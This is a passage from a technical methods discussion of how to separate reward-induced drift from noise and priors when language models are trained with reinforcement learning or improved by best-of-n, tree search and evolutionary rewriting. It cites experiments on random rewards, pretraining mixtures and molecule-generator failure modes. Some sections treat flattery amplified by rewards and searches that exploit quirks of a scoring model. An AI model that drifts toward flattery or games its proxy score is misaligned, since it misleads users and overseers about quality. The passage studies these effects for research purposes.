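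Removing an ingredient and adding it alone can give different results even when neither has side effects. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs, rewarding Python alone raised accuracy, but rewarding correct answers also raised it when Python was forbidden, so Python was sufficient but not necessary for a gain.

Disagreement can also arise simply because a trait approaches its ceiling. If a reward has two parts that each give flattering answers 2 extra points, an ideal optimizer at $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^2\approx7.4$ for each part.

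| Flattery before training | With one part | With both parts | Effect of adding one part alone | Effect of removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 38.1 points | 10.1 points |
| 1% | 6.9% | 35.5% | 5.9 points | 28.6 points |

When flattery starts at 50%, either part alone produces most of the increase, so removing one changes little. When it starts at 1%, each part alone has a small effect, but removing one makes a large difference. In log-odds, each of these effects is 2, so an experimenter who runs all four combinations of the two parts can tell whether adding and removing a part give different results only because the effects are measured in percentages. If the effects still differ in log-odds by more than chance would explain, the parts depend on each other in some other way. For example, if only answers that are both correct and polite receive a reward, being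 polite helps only when the answer is correct.

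## Changing the base model while the reward stays the same

The controls described so far replace the reward. The reverse experiment keeps the reward, the prompts and the algorithm, but starts training from a different base model. If flattery rises by 15 points in one model but not at all in another, the reward alone can't explain the rise.

Models usually start with different amounts of a trait, so the experimenter should compare how much the trait changed in each one. Log-odds are again the better scale, since the same reward changes a percentage less when that percentage starts near 0% or 100%.

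### Pretraining on known mixtures

The cleanest way to vary a base model is to pretrain it from scratch. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text plus varying amounts of three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in code, each with its own recognizable layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language, so the team could see which dataset each answer resembled. They then trained the models on grade-school math problems, mostly with PPO, and rewarded only correct answers.

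This reward doesn't depend on layout, but the models consistently settled on one style. The switch usually happened early and coincided with the largest rise in accuracy. Even a model pretrained only on TinyGSM became more uniform in details that can't affect correctness, such as the type of quotation marks around a comment.

The pretraining data influenced which answer style became dominant. One 150-million-parameter model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. At first, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but it then switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style. Another model, pretrained with eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began with similar shares but switched to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and its accuracy fell.

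TinyGSM answers also started out more accurate in the second model, so the covariance law suggests that their share should grow. The pattern on individual problems may differ from the pooled accuracies, or the PPO updates may have departed from the ideal. Repeated runs would show whether chance could also have determined the outcome.

The drift also depended on model size. After pretraining on all three datasets, the 150-million-parameter model settled on the TinyGSM style, while the 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, even though that had been its rarest style and its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. The reward and the pretraining data were therefore not enough to predict the drift. The experiment also had no arm with random rewards, so it can't show how much of the shift required information about correctness.

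### When the reward is indifferent

A toy model from Geodesic, a group that researches AI alignment, shows how training can amplify one of two behaviors that earn the same reward. A policy chooses among a few actions with probabilities $\pi_i\propto e^{\theta_i}$. Following the exact gradient of the average reward $J$ changes each parameter at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J).$$

If the first two actions both earn the top reward $r$, then

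$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-J).$$

As long as some worse action remains possible, $J$ is below $r$, so the action that started out more common keeps becoming more likely relative to the other.

Suppose a model solves a problem politely 10% of the time, solves it rudely 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. The reward is 1 for a solution and 0 for a failure. Once training raises the success rate to 99%, polite solutions make up 95.6% of successes, up from 66.7%. If the starting shares were swapped, rude solutions would make up 95.6% instead. An ideal optimizer with a KL penalty would keep the starting 2-to-1 ratio in both cases.

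A control run with coin-flip rewards would not show this effect, because the average gradient from those rewards is zero. The shift towards politeness therefore counts as reward-induced drift, even though the reward never preferred polite solutions. Only a run from a model that starts with a different share of polite solutions would show that the prior set the direction of the shift.

Geodesic stresses that the toy model does not prove that language models behave this way. Each action in the toy model has its own parameter, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many responses. With small batches, chance early in training can also determine which of two equally rewarded actions becomes dominant.

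### Raising or suppressing one behavior

Changing a model's prior by fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining from scratch. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of several models, so that one was more likely to recite a particular film quote and the other almost never did. They then trained all versions with the same reward for producing the quote. The table shows how often each version produced it before and after the reward training.

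| Model | Raised copy | Unmodified model | Suppressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Training can reward the quote only when the model produces it. In groups of 16 responses, a quote with a 3.52% probability would appear in 44% of groups, but one with a 0.48% probability would appear in 7%. The zeros come from 10,000 samples, so the true probabilities could be as high as about 0.03%, which is still too rare to come up often in training.

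This design changes one model in a chosen direction, so it gives much better evidence about the prior than comparing unrelated models does. But four fifths of the fine-tuning examples were other film quotes, so the raised copies were also trained to recite quotes in general. A copy fine-tuned only on the other quotes would show how much that training mattered.

How much the prior limits training also depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with one competition problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. Training that rewarded only the right final answer raised this to 10.2%, while training with partial credit for steps in a known solution raised it to 92.2%. The choice of reward made little difference for a copy that started at 26.6%, which reached 85.9% with the first reward and 86.7% with the second. The suppressed copy never reached the right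 answer, but it learned to earn more partial credit.

Training on a reward can add little when the base model is already good at the task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many hard problems models saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning helped most when the models had seen some of these problems, and it helped less once pretraining covered the task well.

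### Identical responses and identical coin flips

When two models train on their own responses, changing the base model also changes the training data. Mao and colleagues separated the two in their experiment with OLMo-2 checkpoints from just before and just after the start of mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected text. They did the following 16 times:

- Each frozen checkpoint wrote four responses to each of 500 arithmetic questions.
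- The team drew one coin flip for each position in this 500-by-4 grid.
- Both checkpoints trained on both sets of responses, with the same coin flips and the same starting values for the weights that training could change.

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of responses. Within each pair of runs, the same wrong answers received rewards by luck, so their number can't explain the difference. Clipping can't explain it either, because the loss in this experiment had none.

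A few large gains dominate these averages. Mao and colleagues planned six statistical tests in advance, and only one survived correction for multiple testing. It showed that, with the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's accuracy moved by an average of 13.6 points up or down, compared with 1.8 for the earlier checkpoint. The tests of whether the later checkpoint gained more did not reach significance. The evidence that the later checkpoint was easier to change is therefore stronger than the evidence that coin flips reliably improved it.

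The scoring rule matters even more, because the models sometimes answered a question and then made up another one, and the scoring program could take its number from the made-up question. The team also scored the responses with everything after the next "Question:" removed.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Original scoring | Scoring only the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% → 3.1% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
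| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% → 18.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% → 5.4% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% → 27.2% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

Under the second rule, the later checkpoint still gains more, but the earlier checkpoint starts out far more accurate than it did under the original rule. Training the earlier checkpoint on coin-flip rewards now makes it worse, whereas under the original rule it seemed barely to respond.

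Sharing the responses doesn't show which difference between the checkpoints mattered. The later checkpoint had been trained on text that included problems in the style of the test, and the learning-rate schedule had also changed.

### Why uninformative rewards can still move a model

Mao and colleagues' proof that coin flips carry no information about correctness rules out one source of improvement, but it doesn't imply that the model will stay still. Let $g$ be the random gradient, with covariance matrix $C_g$, and let $f$ be a smooth measure of behavior, such as the probability of using Python. For a small learning rate $\eta$, Mao and colleagues derive

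$$\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\eta g)-f(\theta)]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,C_g\right).$$

As in the bandit with two equally good arms, the average change is proportional to the square of the learning rate. It also depends on how $f$ curves around the current weights and on which directions the random updates tend to take. The curvature depends on the model, and the directions depend on both the model and the prompts, so the same coin flips can push two models in different directions on average. The formula covers plain gradient steps, and an optimizer such as Adam can add further effects.

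To test the role of the prompts, Mao and colleagues trained a later OLMo-2 checkpoint on coin flips with several kinds of input. The checkpoint scored 20.5% on arithmetic before this training, and every run used the same arithmetic test.

| Training prompts | Runs | Average accuracy afterwards | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions | 32 | 14.0% | 3 | 15 |
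| Unrelated questions with the mathematics instruction | 16 | 23.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the mathematics instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 0 | 0 |

With random tokens, large gains occurred only when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the best such run reached 68.5%. But average accuracy fell, so the instruction made the model's accuracy more changeable without making training helpful overall. The prompts without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "solve", so the instruction was not the only difference.

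Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the range of prompts. They trained models with random rewards on either 100 mathematics prompts or 10,000 varied ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics tests with the narrow set, but with the broad set it barely improved on one test and got worse on another. For a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model, the narrow set lowered accuracy on grade-school problems from 86% to about 32% but left general knowledge mostly intact. The broad set eventually damaged all the abilities they tested.

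They argue that random rewards on narrow prompts strengthen what a model already tends to do, which helps only if those habits are good. They reason partly that likely responses receive chance rewards more often, but these responses also receive chance penalties more often, so something else must determine the direction of the drift. The narrow set also repeated each prompt far more. Training on 100 varied prompts would separate the effect of repetition from that of subject matter.

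### Following one model through pretraining

Mao and colleagues also trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on their own responses, using either correct or coin-flip rewards. They describe three stages, which these checkpoints illustrate:

| Stage | Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
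| Receptive | End of pretraining, before mid-training | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

The third stage was unstable. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change under coin-flip rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 points. It exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. The timing also varied by task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards could raise accuracy on questions about invented facts to 97.5%, but the best arithmetic run reached only 8.5%.

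The two reward arms differed in one other setting. The coin-flip runs included a penalty equivalent to putting $k_1$ in the loss, which adds noise without reliably pulling the model back to its reference. The correct-reward runs did not, so the gap between the arms is not purely due to how informative the reward was.

A model's current score can be a poor guide to how it will respond. Two checkpoints, at 462 and 839 billion tokens, both started at 3.5% on arithmetic. After training on correct rewards, their averages were 5.3% and 31.1%. Mao and colleagues call the property that differs reachability, which they define as the highest expected performance that any permitted training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ can produce from a checkpoint $\theta_0$ within a budget $B$:

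$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0)=\sup_{\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\right].$$

Here $J$ is task performance. If the permitted procedures are those that never use the answer key, coin-flip training is permitted, so its average result is a lower bound on reachability. The best of eight runs doesn't give such a bound, because picking the best run requires the answer key.

### How well the model already fits the task

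Accuracy on a single attempt can miss abilities that a model rarely uses. A common alternative is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose one model solves each problem on 10% of attempts, and another always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the rest. Both have an accuracy of 10%, but the first has a pass@16 of 81.5% and the second has a pass@16 of 10%. Only the first model produces both right and wrong answers to the same problem, so that training can reinforce the right ones.

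In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and logic puzzles with several rewards. They use pass@k to measure how well a model fits a task, and propose that surprising results, such as gains from random rewards, appear mainly where the fit is already good.

Results on a logic test called Operation suggest that random rewards can raise accuracy without contamination. Neither model could complete the test's questions from partial text, but both had high pass@k scores. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 27.2% to 53.6% and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. On MATH-500, which was a good fit only for Qwen, they raised Qwen's score by 16.7 points and lowered Llama's by 5.7.

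A reward for format alone raised Llama's Operation score by 8.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did. Llama's gain from random rewards may therefore have had little to do with reasoning. The rule also has exceptions. On SynLogic, puzzles that fit Qwen poorly, random rewards still raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 10.2%. Correct rewards raised it to 42.6%. This supports the paper's more practical conclusion that accurate rewards matter most on unfamiliar tasks.

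### What a comparison of model families leaves open

Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-7B changes both the model family and the stage of training, because the Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen2.5-7B was a base model. Even two base models of equal size can differ in their pretraining text, tokenizer, architecture and usual answer format. Zhao and colleagues call the reliance on models with undisclosed pretraining data a major confounder in this research.

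Shao and colleagues found that coin-flip rewards helped some Qwen models but not Llama or OLMo. The comparison shows that the effect depends on the model, but it doesn't show which property of the model matters. The label "OLMo" is also too broad, since some OLMo-2 checkpoints gained accuracy from coin-flip rewards and others lost it.

Checkpoints of one model share an architecture and a tokenizer, so a difference between them has fewer possible explanations. They still differ in the amount and kind of text they were trained on, and often in the learning rate. The amount of text alone is a poor predictor of whether reinforcement learning will improve a checkpoint. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18% after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, though some runs from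 early checkpoints failed. The larger OLMo-2 model barely improved on arithmetic after 34 billion tokens, though its pretraining data and the test were also different.

Branching from one checkpoint gives the experimenter more control. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) used a version of this design for AI agents, preparing starting models with different training methods and then applying the same reinforcement-learning recipe to each. The gaps between the models sometimes grew and sometimes narrowed, but their order never reversed.

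To test whether flattering text in pretraining makes a later reward increase flattery, an experimenter could continue pretraining two copies of one checkpoint. Both copies would train on the same number of tokens with the same learning-rate schedule, and the conversations in their training data would differ only in whether the assistant flatters the user. The experimenter would then run reward training several times from each copy, with the same prompts and settings, and compare the drift. Also training both copies on the same set of stored responses would help the experimenter tell whether the flattering text changed the answers the model produced or how it learned from them.

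## Controls for best-of-n, tree search and evolutionary loops

Drift in inference-time search can come from features of the search procedure, but not from clipping or other features of the update rule, because search doesn't change the model's weights. Best-of-n has the fewest features that can cause drift, and the result of its random-score control can be calculated exactly.

### Picking a sample at random

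Draw $n$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ independently from the base model $\pi_0$, give each a fresh random score, and keep the one with the highest score. Let $K$ be the position of the winner. The scores don't depend on what the responses contain, so neither does $K$:

$$P(y_K=y)=\sum_{k=1}^n P(K=k)\,P(y_k=y)=\pi_0(y)\sum_{k=1}^n P(K=k)=\pi_0(y).$$

The samples at every position come from the same distribution, so the winner is an ordinary draw from the base model whichever position wins. This holds for any $n$ and any trait. Any drift in best-of-n beyond chance is therefore reward-induced, if the software works as intended.

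The random arm is still worth running as a test of the software. Coin-flip scores of 0 and 1 produce many ties, and a program that breaks ties by keeping whichever response finished first will favor short ones. Removing duplicates also causes drift. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. The rare answer appears at least once among 16 samples 81% of the time. If the program removes duplicates and then chooses at random, it picks the rare answer in half of those cases, so that answer's share rises from 10% to 41%. Giving each distinct answer a fixed random score has the same effect on average.

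Researchers often report how far best-of-n has moved from the base model by using a formula. If every response has its own score and no single response is likely, the winner's rank $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$ the formula gives 1.84 nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula is an upper bound, disproving the common claim that it is exact. With two equally likely responses, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) places the same bound in a more general theory.

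The true divergence in the random arm is zero, so it would be wrong to report 1.84 nats. The formula assumes that a response determines its score, but the random arm draws a new random score each time. Beirami and colleagues also propose a more accurate estimate based on the winner's probability under the base model, but it relies on the same assumption and would also give about 1.84 for long, improbable responses.

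If scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring of 16 samples has an average score of $16/17$, or about 0.94, although its content is no different from any other sample's. If the experimenter scores it again, the average returns to 0.5. An improvement in the scores used for selection is therefore not evidence that the outputs have changed.

### Tree search and graded discriminators

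Tree search builds an answer in steps and scores the partial answers to decide which to extend. If a program samples several next steps, keeps one at random and repeats, the finished answer is an ordinary draw from the model. But many programs keep partial answers of different lengths and return the first one to be completed. This stopping rule causes drift towards short answers even when the scores are random. For example, suppose one partial answer needs one more step, another needs three, and the program extends one of the two at random each time. The shorter one finishes first 87.5% of the time, because the longer one has to be chosen three times in a row to finish before it.

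A constant score isn't neutral either, because the program still has to choose among the tied candidates. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024), tree search missed 25 database problems that another method solved, even though its scores were based on the correct answers. In 12 of them, it had picked a wrong partial answer from several with the same score.

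Their main experiment varied the accuracy of the discriminator, which scores candidates. CodeLlama-13B-Instruct generated candidate database queries and solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. For each candidate, the program calculated a score $s$ between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the right answer, then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise. This is a dose series like the one with flipped preference labels, except that the errors occur during the search.

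Chen and colleagues compared three ways of using the scores. Re-ranking, like best-of-n, samples several complete answers and keeps the best, and its accuracy rose linearly with $\tau$. Iterative correction, in which the model revises its best answer for up to ten rounds, usually did no better than re-ranking until $\tau$ reached 1. Tree search was consistently worse than both at $\tau=0.8$ or below and overtook them at about 0.9. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

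One likely reason is that this tree search gave each step the highest score among the completed answers that began with it. If five completions are all wrong and 20% of scores are inverted, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets a top score. Tree search runs this risk at every step, whereas re-ranking runs it once per problem. The models are old, so the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 may not apply to current ones. Even so, search could amplify scoring errors in a way that affects a trait such as flattery as well as accuracy.

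The same design would work for studying drift if the random-score arm drew a new score at random instead of inverting the real one. With inversion at $\tau=0.5$, every candidate has an expected score of 0.5, but a half-right query with $s=0.5$ always scores 0.5, while completely right and completely wrong queries each score 1 with probability 0.5. A search that keeps the highest score will therefore avoid half-right queries.

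### When the model rewrites its own outputs

Evolutionary search picks some outputs as parents, has a model rewrite or combine them, scores the results and repeats. Best-of-n has no rewriting step. Rewriting can change a trait even when every output is equally likely to become a parent, and the transmission term of the Price equation measures this change.

For example, a search might start with four answers of 90, 100, 100 and 110 words. It drops the shortest, keeps both 100-word answers and uses the longest twice. Each rewrite moves an answer's length a fifth of the way towards 145 words.

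| Parent's length | Number of rewrites | Length of each rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | (101 if rewritten) | (+11) |
| 100 | 1 | 109 | +9 |
| 100 | 1 | 109 | +9 |
| 110 | 2 | 117 | +7 |

The average length rises from 100 to 113 words. Selection accounts for 5 of the 13 extra words, since the chosen parents average 105, and rewriting accounts for the other 8.

A control with random parents would show an average rise of 9 words rather than 8, because random selection would sometimes choose the 90-word answer, which grows the most when rewritten. The Price equation weights each parent's change by its fitness, as Frank notes, so the transmission term depends partly on selection. Replacing the real scores with random ones would lower the rise by 4 words rather than 5.

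The gap between the two ways of accounting widens with more rounds. Suppose selection keeps adding 5 words per round:

| | Selection term | Rewriting term | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores, one round | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Random parents, one round | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Real scores, ten rounds | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Random parents, ten rounds | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After ten rounds, the Price equation attributes 50 of the 58 added words to selection. But the loop with random parents would have added 40 words, so the scores caused only 18. Once selection by score has pushed the answers past 145 words, rewriting starts to shorten them, which cancels some of the growth credited to selection. The average eventually settles at 165 words, where selection still adds 5 words each round and rewriting removes them, which biologists call mutation-selection balance. An experimenter has to run the loop with random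 parents to find out what the reward caused.

*Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines how language models change programs when they rewrite them without selection. Developers of systems that evolve programs with language models have repeatedly noticed that the rewriting step favors particular program structures. Since the earliest systems, they have counteracted this with diversity-preserving archives and other devices, which make it harder to see how the rewriting behaves by itself. A control arm without selection measures the whole loop without its rewards if it keeps those devices, and the rewriting alone if it removes them too.

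### Where unselected chains end up

Cognitive scientists studied such chains before language models existed. In iterated learning, each learner infers a rule from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 proof that chains of Bayesian learners converge to the learners' prior, which is how probable a learner considers each rule before seeing any examples.

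The key step is short. Let $p(h)$ be the prior probability of rule $h$ and $p(d|h)$ the probability that it produces examples $d$. A learner who sees $d$ picks a rule $h'$ at random with its posterior probability $p(h'|d)$. If the current learner's rule follows the prior, the next learner's does too:

$$\sum_h p(h)\sum_d p(d|h)\,p(h'|d)=\sum_d p(d)\,p(h'|d)=p(h').$$

As long as the chain can get from any rule to any other, repeated rounds lead to this distribution from any starting point.

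Suppose each writer in a chain learns from a single text by the previous writer, and that text matches its author's style 90% of the time. Before reading it, each learner considers a plain style 80% likely and a flowery style 20% likely. If the first writer is flowery, the chance that the current writer is plain is 37% after one round, 57% after two and 77% after five, even though nothing in the chain rewards plain writing.

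The result depends on each learner sampling from the posterior. If each learner instead chose the more probable style, these chains would spend half their time in each style. Under that same rule, if texts matched their author's style only 70% of the time, every learner would choose the plain style. Rewriting at low temperature may similarly hide or exaggerate a language model's biases, so the unselected arm should use the same temperature as the real search.

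Chains of learners can converge quickly. In experiments by Kalish and colleagues, people learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. The chains settled on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relationship they started with. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) describes a simple model of language evolution with $n$ possible languages, in which learners stop learning anything new after a number of rounds at most proportional to $\log n\,\log\log n$. Learners who see more examples per round usually stay near the starting point for longer.

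A prior can also favor consistency without favoring any particular option. *Neutral evolution* (2011) discusses Bayesian learners of this kind, whose chains behave like neutral evolution in biology. One chain might settle mostly on the plain style and another on the flowery one, so the experimenter needs several chains, as with neutral sampling drift.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains to estimate what a model assumes by default, but acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites evidence that similar dynamics appear in learners trained by gradient-based optimization, because they also learn and reproduce imperfectly.

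*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tested chains of language models in which each model received the previous model's text and produced a new one. The researchers tracked toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and found attractors, which are levels that a property tends to approach along the chain. The attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length, and they depended on the model, its size, the instructions and the starting text. A loop that barely changes length may therefore still change tone, and a change to the rewriting prompt requires a new unselected arm.

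The level that a rewriting chain approaches can differ from the average of the model's first answers. In the example with four answers, the first answers averaged 100 words, but rewriting without selection moved them towards 145, the length the model favors when rewriting. Someone who sampled only first answers would miss this drift. An attractor is easier to recognize when some chains start from short answers and others from long ones. After ten rounds of rewriting without selection in this example, answers that started at 50 words would average 135, and those that started at 240 would average 155.

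### Random parents in genetic programming

Genetic programming evolves computer programs by selecting some as parents and recombining or mutating their code. Its best-known form of drift is bloat, in which programs keep growing without getting better. *Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) compares runs with and without selection by fitness, using programs that steer an artificial ant along a trail. It concludes that selection causes the growth.

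This could happen without the fitness score favoring long programs. Once a search has found a good solution, most of the successful offspring are other versions of it with the same score, and there are many more long versions than short ones. Suppose a program can end with up to five useless instructions, each of one of three kinds. It has one version with none, three with one, and 243 with five. A search that chose among all 364 versions at random would pick one with five useless instructions 67% of the time.

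The growth is reward-induced because it disappears when selection ignores fitness, but its size also depends on how the search changes programs. Langdon (1998) tested two kinds of mutation on the ant problem. Simulated annealing and hill climbing, which don't evolve a population, produced bloat with the ordinary mutation but not with one designed to be length-neutral. Population search produced bloat with both. Langdon concluded that bloat has two causes: searches tend to sample larger programs when the mutation has no length bias, and competition within a population favors longer programs because they usually copy themselves more accurately. Comparing only the usual population search with and without fitness would not have separated these causes.

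Programs can change even without selection. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) describes earlier work by Dignum and Poli on repeated crossover, which swaps pieces of code between two programs. When every program had the same fitness, crossover was strongly biased towards producing short ones. If unselected programs shrink while selected ones grow, a before-and-after comparison understates the effect of selection.

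*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) reports that average program size wandered up and down when selection was off. A population that happened to reach tiny programs got stuck there, because crossover between tiny programs produces more tiny programs. Runs with randomly chosen parents therefore need to be repeated, and their average can depend on how many have already got stuck.

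Even weak selection can sustain drift, so an experimenter can't treat a loop as unselected just because nearly all its outputs now earn full marks. Langdon evolved populations of 500 programs, choosing each parent as the fittest of seven drawn at random. In a typical run, every program had reached the maximum score by generation 312, yet the programs kept growing. Crossover still occasionally broke one, and the broken programs tended to be smaller than average. A single broken program affects about 14 of the 1,000 parent choices in a generation. Over thousands of generations, removing these programs was enough to sustain the growth.

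### Repeated sampling and code evolution

In modern code evolution, a language model rewrites the programs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, with two simpler methods that don't use scores to choose what the model sees next. One samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other generates a set of programs, shows the model a random subset of those that ran successfully, asks for a new set, and repeats this for a few generations.

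The comparison covered nine mathematical problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems and tied on two. Repeated sampling with random examples beat ShinkaEvolve on four and tied on two. ShinkaEvolve was run once per problem because of the cost, so small differences could be due to chance.

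The results show that good scores at this budget often didn't require an elaborate loop. They don't isolate the effect of choosing parents by score, because ShinkaEvolve also edited files instead of rewriting them and used cheaper models for some calls. The method with random examples still did some selection, since it excluded programs that failed to run. If short programs crash less often, that filter would favor them.

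Gideoni and colleagues also showed that the prompt and the formulation of the problem can strongly affect results. With its usual prompt, which contains expert hints about packing circles, ShinkaEvolve found the best known result of an earlier study in all three runs. With only minimal hints, it did so in one run out of three. On another problem, all three methods reached 0.3521 (lower is better). After the researchers reformulated that problem, all three reached 0.3482.

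When the methods designed scaffolds (sequences of model calls) for solving competition mathematics problems, evaluation noise led all of them to overestimate the scaffolds they chose. The searches had scored each scaffold on three passes through the questions. When the team evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times on the same questions, accuracy was lower, and there was no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. This drop is expected because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. If 20 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 50% and the search scores each on 90 independent answers, the best score will be about 60% on average.

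Other recent studies change one part of the loop at a time. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, replace the rule for choosing parents and keep every other component and budget the same. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) compares four parent-selection setups and, in separate experiments, tests other parts of its loop with the model, temperature, starting program and number of rewrites fixed. It doesn't report a comparison as causal if two parts changed at once. Its arms also keep the same record of which questions each program has solved, because removing one feature could otherwise remove the loop's memory too.

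Scores can still influence a search that selects parents at random. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (2026) describes uniform selection, which picks parents from the archive of earlier programs with equal probability, as independent of fitness. This is true of the selection step, but if the archive admits only the 20 best programs out of 100, picking from it at random still favors high scores. Many loops also include each parent's score in the prompt. A random control arm therefore has to remove scores from archive admission, the prompt and the stopping rule, as well as from parent selection.

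### The dispute over molecule design

Chemists have debated a different control, in which the search uses the real score and the experimenter checks its outputs with other scoring models. Renz and colleagues, in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, examined programs that design molecules to score well on a model of biological activity. If the search had found properties that make a molecule active, a second model trained for the same purpose should also score its molecules highly.

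The study used three datasets, each with known activities against one target protein. It divided each dataset into two halves with equal proportions of active molecules and trained three random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote:

- The optimization model, trained on the first half, supplied the score for the search.
- The model control used the same half but a different random seed.
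- The data control was trained on the second half.

Each model's score was the share of its trees that classified a molecule as active. Renz and colleagues ran three search methods: a genetic algorithm, a neural network repeatedly fine-tuned on its own best molecules, and a swarm method that explores a numerical representation of molecules. The optimization score rose during the search, while the control scores lagged well behind and sometimes fell. They concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of the model that produced the optimization score and of its training data. They proposed stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

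In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) objected that nobody had checked whether the models agreed before the search began. They held out a tenth of each dataset, trained the three models on the rest and compared their scores on the held-out molecules and close variants of them. The models already disagreed on these molecules. Among those with the highest optimization scores, the data control score differed from the optimization score by about 0.3 on average. For the target EGFR, even molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the optimization model scored below 0.2 on the data control.

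They then calculated what control scores to expect if the search did nothing worse than pick molecules with high optimization scores. If $P_t(s)$ is the distribution of optimization scores at step $t$ of the search, and $P(c\mid s)$ is the distribution of control scores among the unsearched molecules with optimization score $s$, the expected distribution is

$$P_t(c)=\sum_s P(c\mid s)\,P_t(s).$$

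The control scores during the searches did not fall below the range this calculation predicted. Renz and colleagues had also found that the generated molecules resembled the first half of the data more than the second. Langevin and colleagues found the same resemblance for two of the three targets among high-scoring molecules that did not come from a search.

In best-of-n, a large gap between the selection score and the control score can appear even when the search has exploited nothing. Suppose each output gets two independent random scores, uniform between 0 and 1, and the first is used to pick the best of 16 while the second serves as the control. The winner averages 0.94 on the first score and 0.5 on the second, although selection hasn't changed the distribution of outputs.

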